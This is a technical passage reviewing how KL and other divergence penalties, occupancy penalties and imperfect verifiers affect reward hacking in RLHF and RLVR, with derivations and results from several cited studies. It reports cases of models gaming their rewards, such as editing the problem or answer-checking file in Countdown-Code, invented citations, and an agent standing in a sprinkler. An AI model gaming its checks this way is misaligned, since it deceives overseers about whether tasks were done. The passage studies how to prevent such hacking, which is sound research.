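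Latham and Moharrami derive the same shift for any second reward with weight λ. The log odds between two responses change by (first reward gap + λ × second reward gap)/β, and λ can be raised until the second reward reaches a required average. They tested this on about 74,000 response pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, with β at 0.3. Safety was the main reward, and the average helpfulness score had to reach −0.6473. The learned λ raised that average from −0.8867 under the reference policy to −0.6479. Both scores came from reward models they fitted themselves. The requirement covers only the average, so individual prompts can fall well short.

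The same approach can be used to calculate the fine needed to reach a target share. With s = +1, β = 0.5 and reverse KL, reducing a behavior from 1% under the reference to 0.1% requires an average fine of about 2.16 points. One point cancels the reward advantage, and the other 1.16 moves the log odds from the reference's value to the target.

### Penalising only the undesired share

A two-class penalty uses only the undesired share p, so it takes no account of which outputs make up each class. The chain rule gives the exact difference between this and the full penalty:

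full KL = class-level KL + p × KL within the undesired class + (1 − p) × KL within the desired class

The class-level KL is the two-class formula. Each within-class term compares the policy's distribution over that class with the reference's, with both rescaled to sum to 1.

If all responses in each class earn the same reward, both within-class terms are zero at the optimum, and the two penalties give the same p*. In this case, the chi-squared and forward-KL results above also hold for the full divergences.

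The results differ when rewards vary within a class. A two-class penalty lets the policy move all of a class's probability to its highest-reward member without increasing the penalty, so the relevant reward gap is the highest undesired reward minus the highest desired reward. Under the full penalty, moving a whole class onto a response that makes up a fraction q of it adds ln(1/q) nats to that class's KL. The move raises the objective only if the response's reward exceeds the class average by more than β ln(1/q).

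The difference can be large. In the earlier example of invented citations, answers with convincing fake citations make up one in ten thousand of the reference policy's outputs and score half a point higher than honest answers.

| β | Invented citations, full reverse KL | Invented citations, reverse KL on the share alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 11% |
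| 0.1 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 99.6% |

With a penalty on the share alone, invented citations increase at every β, and all of them are convincing fakes. A developer who tracked only the undesired share could see it rise from 1% to 2.7% at β = 0.5 and miss that convincing fakes had become 270 times more common. This penalty also doesn't preserve variety among honest answers. If one earns a thousandth of a point more than the rest, it is the only honest answer the optimal policy gives, however large β is.

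### Other divergences in preference training

Early experiments with other divergences used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the reverse-KL optimum to express reward differences in terms of the log ratio of policy to reference probability, then fits these log ratios to people's choices.

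*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the logarithm with the slope of f for other f-divergences. Its method excludes chi-squared and total variation, which for two classes is the absolute-difference penalty, because these penalties can set a probability to exactly zero. Different low rewards then lead to the same zero, so the reward can't be recovered from the policy.

Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, was trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on the preferences was 67.2% with reverse KL and 54.3% with forward KL. Forward KL gave more varied text, scoring 0.210 on a measure of distinct word pairs, compared with 0.151 for reverse KL. Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two, came close to reverse KL on both measures, at 66.8% and 0.159.

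Lower accuracy under forward KL is consistent with its slow removal of punished outputs. But the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences, so part of the accuracy gap may come from penalty strength. The experiment also did not measure any particular undesired behavior. In separate PPO runs, Wang and colleagues found that putting a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty inside the reward made training unstable, because these penalties varied far more than reverse KL.

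*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that reverse KL is too weak when the reward is learned from limited data. Preference data sampled from the reference contains few of the responses that the reference rarely gives, so the learned reward is least reliable for them. The paper measures this risk by the ratio of policy to reference probability, averaged over the policy's responses, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus 1. If a policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the average ratio is a million, while the reverse KL is only 13.8 nats.

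Their method adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty by changing one line of DPO. They prove that the amount of data it needs depends on how well the data covers the policy that the learned policy is compared with, whereas earlier guarantees for DPO and PPO depended on the worst-covered policy. The proof assumes that the preferences reflect the true reward, so the guarantee covers errors from too little data but not errors from labelers who prefer convincing fakes.

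These alternatives have had little effect on common practice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still used KL from a reference policy as of 2026, and that many other penalties disappeared by the next generation of models. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes mixed chi-squared as a stronger restraint than reverse KL, but notes that there is still no unified analysis of the whole f-divergence family.

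### Penalising the states an agent visits

For agents that act over many steps, the designer must also choose what the penalty compares. The usual penalty, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes, compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state and averages over the states that the trained policy reaches. This can fail to catch behavior in which a few unusual actions lead to a state that yields reward for a long time. The agent is penalized for the actions that lead to that state, but it can then act just as the reference would and keep collecting the reward without further penalty.

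Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead penalise the difference between the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state or takes each action in it. In their insulin simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step had similar action probabilities, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range much of the time, and this difference shows up in the occupancy measures.

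They derive their penalty from the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward over the reference's behavior. If r is positive, a policy is guaranteed not to do worse than the reference on the true reward whenever

gain in proxy reward ≥ σ√(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not explain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that the rule keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation is weak.

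The guarantee does not cover the simplest two-class case, in which every undesired output earns a point more than every desired one, because r is then negative. In the invented-citations example r is positive, because the reward model scores nearly all of the reference's answers correctly. If honest answers have a true value of 1 and invented citations 0, r is 0.989 and the rule gives a coefficient of about 0.015. The steady-state share of invented citations is then about 0.05%, compared with about 0.09% for the lowest share that reverse KL can reach at any β. In practice, the developer would need enough reliable judgments of quality to estimate r.

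Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks in which the proxy reward omits or distorts part of the goal:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, a controlled car blocks the on-ramp so that highway traffic can move freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown measures.
- In glucose control, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
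- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.
- In chatbot training, a 70-million-parameter reward model is the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the occupancy columns count states and actions together.

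| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
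| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In the glucose task, switching from actions to occupancy made a large difference, while switching from KL to chi-squared made little. Chi-squared brought a large further gain only in the tomato task. With a penalty on states alone, KL did slightly better than chi-squared on the pandemic task (−10.24 against −10.68). But KL over states fails when reward errors are extreme enough, as a later section covers.

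For a chatbot that gives a single answer, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the chatbot row compares only the divergences. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, but chi-squared was more reliable. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's answers to the reference's between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time in the five chi-squared runs. The KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8% because one of them hacked its reward. One failure in five runs is suggestive, but too little to estimate how often KL would fail.

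Choosing the best coefficients also required knowing the true reward, which developers usually don't, and a small error could make results much worse. In the traffic task, an action-KL coefficient of 0.00025 gave a median of −1.33 thousand, while 0.0001 gave −45.72 thousand. Occupancy chi-squared showed a similar drop at lower coefficients, from −1.15 thousand at 0.00004 to −54.35 thousand at 0.00001. Occupancy penalties are also harder to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the ratios between the two policies' visits and clipped its output because large ratios made training unstable. Clipping limits the penalty for the most unusual behavior, where chi-squared should have its main advantage.

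### When no penalty weight works

Tuning the penalty coefficient helps only if some value of it favours the intended behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference policy, a hacking policy that maximised the observed reward, and an intended policy that maximised the true reward. They then tested whether any coefficient would rank the intended policy above the other two.

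Write J for a policy's observed reward and D for its divergence from the reference. To beat the reference, the intended policy needs a weight below its reward gain divided by its divergence:

weight < (J of intended − J of reference) / D of intended

If the hack pays more and lies further from the reference, the weight must also be large enough to cancel the hack's extra reward:

weight > (J of hack − J of intended) / (D of hack − D of intended)

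Suppose the reference policy has a reward of 10, the intended policy 14 and the hack 20, with divergences from the reference of 2 for the intended policy and 8 for the hack. The intended policy ranks first at any penalty weight between 1 and 2. If the hack's divergence is only 3, no weight ranks the intended policy first, because the weight would have to be both below 2 and above 6. A hack that has a higher reward than the intended policy and is no further from the reference ranks above the intended policy at every weight.

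Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training seeds, using occupancy KL and the square root of occupancy chi-squared. Both divergences depend on how random the policies are, so the researchers tried two kinds of policy. A "soft" policy chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. A "5% random" policy chooses a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The table shows the share of seeds in which at least one weight worked.

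| Task | Soft, root chi-squared | Soft, KL | 5% random, root chi-squared | 5% random, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where flipping a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, no penalty weight worked in any seed. Elsewhere, the choice of divergence mattered less than how the policies picked actions, which changed the Box Moving result from 0% to as much as 60%.

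The test compares only three fixed policies. Training could find a fourth that scores higher on the penalised objective than all of them, and that policy might still improve on the reference. If a seed fails the test, then the penalty cannot select the intended policy, but training would not necessarily end in hacking. Seeds that pass may need different penalty weights from one another.

The tomato results look inconsistent with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose occupancy chi-squared penalty reached 9.17 on a similar task, above the 8.54 from training on the true reward. The reference policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues took a policy trained on the true reward and made 10% of its actions random, so good behavior was already close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy trained briefly in a version of the task without the hack, which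 was further from the intended behavior.

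## A verifier that accepts some wrong answers

The examples so far gave undesired outputs a higher or lower reward than desired ones. A pass/fail verifier that accepts some wrong answers gives them the same reward as correct answers. For example, a code verifier with three tests returns 1 for any program that passes all three, even if it fails on other inputs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, study what training does to such answers. They define the hack fraction as the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. A hack here is any wrong answer that passes, including an honest mistake.

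### Why the optimum keeps the reference's hack fraction

Take one prompt, and let A be the set of accepted answers and H the hacks among them. Assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. Three lines then prove that the KL-penalised optimum has the same hack fraction as the reference policy:

1. As derived earlier, π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
2. Every accepted answer has r = 1, so π*(H) = ref(H) × exp(1/β) / Z and π*(A) = ref(A) × exp(1/β) / Z.
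3. Dividing one by the other gives π*(H)/π*(A) = ref(H)/ref(A), whatever the value of β.

The total share of hacks (wrong answers the verifier accepts) still rises, because the optimal policy gives less probability to rejected answers and more to accepted ones. For example, if the reference policy's answers to a prompt are 40% correct, 5% wrong but accepted, and 55% rejected, the share of hacks rises above 5%.

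| β | Correct | Hacks | Rejected | Hack fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 5% | 55% | 1 in 9 |
| 1 | 61.3% | 7.7% | 31.0% | 1 in 9 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 9.5% | 14.2% | 1 in 9 |
| 0.2 | 88.2% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 1 in 9 |
| Approaching 0 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 1 in 9 |

The total share of wrong answers, including hacks, falls from 60% to 11.1%, but no positive β takes it below that. The hack fraction sets this floor, which is high on prompts that the reference rarely solves. If only 1% of the reference's answers are correct and the same 5% are hacks, the share of hacks approaches 83% as β falls.

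By the same formula, the optimal policy is at least as accurate as the reference. Z is never larger than exp(1/β), so a correct answer to any prompt is at least as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference. If a run's accuracy on its training prompts falls below the reference's while its reward rises, the policy is not at the optimum.

The proof applies only to answers with equal rewards. If the verifier instead returns the fraction of tests passed, as Mellum2's does, the optimal policy preserves the reference policy's proportions only among answers with the same score. A correct program that passes every test then becomes more likely relative to a wrong one that passes two out of three.

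### Pooling over prompts

Studies often report the hack fraction across all prompts, dividing total hacks by total accepted answers. This pooled figure can change even if the fraction on every prompt stays the same. Suppose the reference passes an easy prompt 90% of the time with no hacks, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, with hacks making up half of those passes.

| | Easy prompt accepted | Hard prompt accepted | Hacks on hard prompt | Pooled hack fraction |
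|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 45.1% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| β approaching 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The fraction is 0 on the easy prompt and one half on the hard prompt throughout. The pooled figure rises because the hard prompt contributes a growing share of the accepted answers. As β approaches 0, Li and colleagues show, the total change is

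−Cov(a, ρ) / average of a

where a is the reference's acceptance rate on a prompt, ρ is its hack fraction there, and the covariance runs over prompts. The pooled figure therefore rises if hacks are more common among accepted answers on harder prompts. In their experiment this effect alone would add 0.057.

A rise in the pooled figure is still bad for users, because they receive more hacks. But it doesn't show that training has favoured hacks over correct answers. To find that out, a developer has to compare the two on each prompt separately.

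### How training on one prompt affects another

Actual training takes gradient steps, often without a KL penalty, and these steps can change the hack fraction. One cause operates within a single prompt. A policy-gradient update raises an accepted answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, so common accepted answers gain on rare ones. If every answer has its own adjustable parameter, the log ratio of two accepted answers changes at a rate proportional to

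(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

where π₁ and π₂ are their current probabilities and V is the prompt's pass rate. In the 40%/5% example, this favours the correct answer. It favours the hack on prompts where the model already gives the hack more often.

The other cause is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes "17" more likely as the answer to 3 × 4 can also make it more likely as the answer to 7 × 8. The size of this effect depends on the dot product of the gradients of these two probabilities, which measures how much a step that raises one also raises the other.

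Training also subtracts the prompt's average reward, V, from the reward of each answer. The update therefore raises the probability of "17" with weight 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and lowers it with weight V where the verifier rejects it. Suppose the model gives "17" equally often on all 64 prompts, the gradients overlap equally, and V is 0.5. If the verifier accepts "17" on 16 prompts, the net push is 16 × 0.5 − 48 × 0.5 = −16, so "17" becomes rarer on every prompt. If the verifier accepts it on 48 prompts, the net push is +16, so "17" becomes more common.

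In this simple case, "17" becomes more likely when the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the pass rate V. Because V rises as training succeeds, a hack can spread early and shrink later. At V = 0.9, for example, an answer that passes on 48 prompts and fails on 16 has a net push of 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6.

A real model gives the same wrong answer more often on some prompts than on others. The relevant share is then the fraction of the model's probability for that answer, weighted by gradient overlap, that falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it. This calculation does not use the verifier's overall error rate.

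Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a related condition for the pooled hack fraction, q, under exact gradient training without a penalty. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log probabilities of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hack fraction grows when

(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also moves the model from correct answers towards hacks. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so hacks can reinforce their own growth. In a small simulation, accuracy rose throughout when hacks started as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

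### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters on a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every answer. The 64 prompts are multiplication problems with two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". The policy is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters.

They first trained this model on a mixture of correct answers, random strings and a 3% share of wrong answers that the verifier would accept. The mixture varied by prompt, so the base model solved some products most of the time and others almost never. Its accuracy was 0.441 and its hack fraction was 0.128.

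The verifier accepts the correct answer and exactly one wrong string on every prompt. The settings range from a different accepted wrong string for each prompt to the same one for all 64 prompts. In every setting, the verifier's error rate is one wrong string in 99. Training ran for 400 steps without a KL penalty, with ten random seeds per setting.

| | Hack fraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.128 | 0.441 |
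| After training, a different wrong string on each prompt | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After training, the same wrong string on all prompts | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Training removed most hacks when each wrong string passed on only one prompt. When a single string passed on all prompts, the average share of hacks ended slightly above the base model's, but that rise is not reliable. The ten runs finished between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, and the mean without the highest run would also be about 0.11. The difference between these two extremes is clearer than the rise over the base model.

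To check that shared parameters caused this difference, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer, which started from the same base model and trained only on that prompt. The shared model's hack fraction had risen by 0.021 for each doubling of the number of prompts with the same wrong string. With separate copies, the rise was 0.002, and its confidence interval included zero. When all prompts had the same accepted string, using separate copies reduced the hack fraction by 0.090 and reached an accuracy of 0.959. This is strong evidence that shared parameters were the cause, because the architecture and the starting point were the same.

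Li and colleagues ran another control to separate the verifier's errors from the model's existing tendencies. They trained a base model to give one wrong string at a similar rate on every prompt, then changed only which prompts the verifier accepted it on. Even when the verifier accepted the string on half the prompts, the shared model suppressed it more than a policy with separate parameters did. In the main experiment, accepting a string on a quarter of the prompts caused less suppression, because the base model had learned to give it mostly on prompts where the verifier accepted it. Those prompts accounted for 68% of the model's total probability for the string, compared with 25% in the control.

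The calculation from shared gradients is only a rough guide to the direction of change. Its sign matched that of the exact cross-prompt effect for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. The effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it includes.

### Dependence on step size

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, determined whether hacks increased or decreased overall. For their main results, Li and colleagues used the smallest learning rate that came within 0.001 of the best verifier reward, because a developer could choose it the same way without the true answers. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from the base model for Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and for GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt.

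| Method | Learning rate | Different wrong string on each prompt | Same wrong string on all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, exact gradients | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 |

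The hack fraction is higher in the last column in every row, but the values in either column can be positive or negative. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 turned an uncertain change into a large one in all ten runs. When all prompts had the same wrong string, the verifier's reward was close to 1 at both rates, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from the reward.

*SimHack* (2026) also finds that changing the learning rate, the order of the prompts or the number of sampled responses led to markedly different rates of hacking over time, even with the same initial policy. A forecast based only on how often the reference policy hacks can therefore be wrong, even for the same model and verifier.

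### Adding the KL penalty

A KL penalty moves the trained policy back towards the reference's mix of accepted answers. When the verifier accepted a different wrong string for each prompt, raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to the base model's value and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

About two-thirds of that loss was unavoidable once the hack fraction returned to the reference policy's value. At that value, 13% of accepted answers are wrong, so even a policy that gives only accepted answers can be correct at most 87% of the time. The rest of the loss came from rejected answers, which keep some probability at β = 0.3. Training without a penalty produced a policy that was correct more than 87% of the time.

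The penalty could instead reduce the hack fraction if all prompts had the same accepted string and the learning rate were high. Unpenalised training at a rate of 0.003 raised the hack fraction by 0.600, so returning to the reference's mix would remove most of the hacks. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Developers can't tell which mix is better from the verifier's reward alone.

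The penalty limits how much the probability of a hack can grow, but the guaranteed limit is loose. Moya and colleagues show that, for exact gradient training that starts at the reference, the KL is at most (1 − initial acceptance rate)/β and the probability of a hack can change by at most √(KL/2). With 45% of answers accepted at the start and β = 0.5, these limits are 1.1 nats and 74 percentage points. The optimum in the earlier example raises that probability by only 4.5 points. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 points would require a β of 27.5, at which the optimal acceptance rate rises only from 45% to 45.9%.

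### Which errors to fix

Developers who find errors in a verifier usually can't fix them all. Li and colleagues compared two patches that took the same effort. They trained a base model to give two kinds of wrong answer, one string shared by all prompts and another string specific to each prompt. The unpatched verifier accepted both kinds. One patch rejected the shared string, and the other rejected all the prompt-specific strings. Each patch removed 64 accepted errors, so counting the remaining errors would not distinguish the patched verifiers.

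At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy reached 0.987 after the patch for the common string and 0.909 after the patch for the specific strings. At 0.003 the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in all these conditions.

Shared parameters probably explain most of the gap at the higher learning rate but not at the lower one. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt still had a 6-point gap, because the base model gave the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 32 of the 38 points at the higher learning rate and 2 of the 8 at the lower one, where the confidence interval includes zero. The advice to fix common mistakes first therefore matters most when training is already likely to amplify them.

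Finding those mistakes takes information the verifier does not supply. Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on two accepted answers would leave every reward and gradient unchanged. A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends only on the policy and the reference. The proof rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling, so a penalty may still work on a particular task.

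One experiment tested an alternative, which also trains the model against hacks, meaning wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With training against hacks found by checking every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and checking a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%. The checks used perfect labels, which human reviewers of real code would not provide.

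### Inherited or amplified

Researchers studying larger models disagree about whether hacks come from the base model or from reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, makes the most detailed case that they come from the base model. Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, without a KL penalty. One version of each model received its reward from the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 automatically generated tests.

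About 15% of the main model's programs that passed the original tests failed the larger set, and this share stayed flat over 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps on the other two models also showed no growth, although the statistical test on one of them had little power to detect it. Among programs that passed the weak tests, the untrained models gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained ones on 9 of 11 recurring errors, or 7 of 11 with a different way of averaging. After 400 steps, the main model's two versions differed by only 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks.

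Two features of the experiment weaken the case. The main model produced 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger test set, but an audit confirmed only 48% of them as wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. Accuracy on held-out Python tasks also improved by less than 3 points, so the policy may not have moved far enough to show amplification.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, support the related claim that training tolerates verifier errors. While training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code, they reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of the score from training without reversals, though the confidence interval at 20% allowed a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing a group's results reverses its update,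 so at 20% the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size (0.8 − 0.2). But the errors change each time the model sees a prompt, so no wrong program earns a reward consistently. The result is therefore little evidence about a test suite that always misses the same bug.

The evidence for amplification comes from errors that persist. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also pass by editing either the problem or the file that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2% cheated. These models started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, and two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended above 96%. Some models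 also replaced correct solutions with hacks. The KL-penalised optimum for a pass/fail reward with a fixed hack fraction cannot explain this loss of accuracy, because it never lowers accuracy in this way.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating demonstrations, and the model trained on the test reward alone again quickly learned to exploit it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced systematic verifier errors by hand and found that they could slow learning, stop it early or make it collapse. The verifier's overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, copying the hint passes on every prompt, and copying almost entirely replaced correct answers.

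Li and colleagues suggest that the two groups of studies differ in how widely each hack works. Each wrong program in Zhang's experiment is specific to one task, whereas editing the test file passes on every problem. Shared parameters would then hold back Zhang's hacks and amplify those of Khalifa and colleagues. The model's own probabilities could also explain why most of Khalifa and colleagues' models did not hack without the cheating demonstrations. If a model almost never edits the test file, training has few such edits to reward, even though they would work on every problem.

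The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the relevant share of probability in either experiment. Zhang found a flat share of hacks, while the multiplication model strongly suppressed hacks that passed on only one prompt. Llama 3.1-8B is also hard to fit to this explanation, because its rate of hacking on Countdown-Code stayed near zero after fine-tuning on the same cheating demonstrations. It may have given the hack a lower probability at the start, or something else about its earlier training may have mattered.

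The small size of the multiplication model also limits how far its results generalize. Its answers are two digits long, so a shared mistake has to be the same string on every prompt. Two programs written by a language model may cheat in the same way without sharing a line, and their gradients may overlap much less, or more. Li and colleagues also trained the hacks into their base model, so the experiment can't show how a model discovers one on its own. They propose estimating the overlap from the model outputs that Zhang released, which would test the explanation on real code.

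## Rare bad outputs that training stops sampling

When the reward punishes an output and β is small, the output's steady-state share can be less than one in a million. Its share after training usually stays far above that, because training reduces the share more slowly as the output becomes rarer. A run that learns from samples may also stop sampling the output altogether, and then no update corrects its share directly.

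### How fast the undesired share falls

Suppose a single adjustable number, the log odds z = logit p, controls the undesired share. The objective is sp − βD(p), where D is the two-class reverse KL. Its slope with respect to p is s − β(z − z0), where z0 is the log odds under the reference policy. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so gradient ascent gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p)[s − β(z − z0)]

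where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates.

The term in brackets is the reward gap minus the pull of the penalty. Training starts at the reference, where z = z0, so the penalty has no effect at first. As z falls, the pull grows until it cancels the reward gap at z = z0 + s/β, which gives the steady-state share. This is the only fixed point because p(1 − p) is never zero at a finite z.

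The factor p(1 − p) determines how fast z changes. The policy draws an undesired output with probability p, and each such draw moves z in proportion to 1 − p. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives the same 1 − p factor for a policy with any number of actions. If training subtracts the average reward, draws of the undesired output account for a fraction 1 − p of the expected change in z, which is 99% when p = 1%.

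Without a penalty and with s negative, p changes at a rate of −|s|p²(1 − p)². For small p this means that 1/p grows at the constant rate |s|:

1/p ≈ 1/p0 + |s|t

The share therefore falls only as 1/(|s|t). If it starts at 1% and s = −1, the first halving takes about 100 units of time, the second 200 and the third 400. Reaching one in a million takes about a million units.

With a penalty, the bracket near the fixed point is −β(z − z*), where z* is the steady-state log odds. The remaining distance then shrinks exponentially at the rate βp*(1 − p*). Exponential decay is eventually faster than 1/t, but this rate is tiny when p* is tiny. In the example with p0 = 1%, s = −1 and β = 0.1, p* is about one in 2.2 million and the rate is 0.000000046, so reducing the distance by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes 22 million units of time.

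Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove similar results for policies that choose among a fixed set of actions and are trained with exact gradients. Without a penalty, the shortfall in reward after t training steps shrinks like 1/t, and no faster rate is possible at ordinary learning rates. With a bonus for varied output, the distance from the optimum shrinks exponentially, but the guaranteed rate is proportional to the smallest action probability. Adding β ln ref(y) to each reward turns this bonus into a reverse-KL penalty, so their argument about the rate also applies to that penalty.

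One of their simulations shows how much the starting probability matters. The three actions earned rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy started with 94% of its probability on the worst one. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

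### Removing the slow factor

A multiplicative update avoids the p(1 − p) factor. For a learning rate η, it sets the new probability of each response in proportion to

(old probability)^(1 − ηβ) × (reference probability)^(ηβ) × exp(η × reward)

In log odds, this update changes z by η[s − β(z − z0)]. The distance from the steady state shrinks at rate β, however rare the output is. With η = 1/β, a single update reaches the optimum.

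Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that this kind of update comes within ε of the optimum in on the order of (1/(ηβ)) ln(1/ε) steps. Their setting again uses a bonus for variety instead of a reference policy. The rare action's probability is not a factor in this step count. The update is a form of natural policy gradient, which rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy's probabilities.

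The next table shows how long each method takes to reduce the remaining distance by a factor of e near the steady state, for p0 = 1% and s = −1.

| β | Steady-state share | Ordinary gradient | Multiplicative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 270 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 1,500 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0068% | 73,000 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 22 million | 10 |

Lowering β reduces the long-run share of undesired outputs, but training takes much longer to reach that share. Here is the number of undesired outputs per million over training, from the same starting point:

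| Time t | Ordinary gradient, β = 0 | Ordinary gradient, β = 0.1 | Multiplicative update, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 9,100 | 9,100 | 18 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,100 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 910 | 1,100 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 150 | 0.46 |
| 1 million | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.46 |

After 1,000 units with the ordinary gradient at β = 0.1, the share of bad outputs is still about 2,300 times its steady-state value. Removing the penalty would have made little difference by then. A developer who sees bad outputs at 0.1% and lowers β further would be changing a term that has barely affected them so far.

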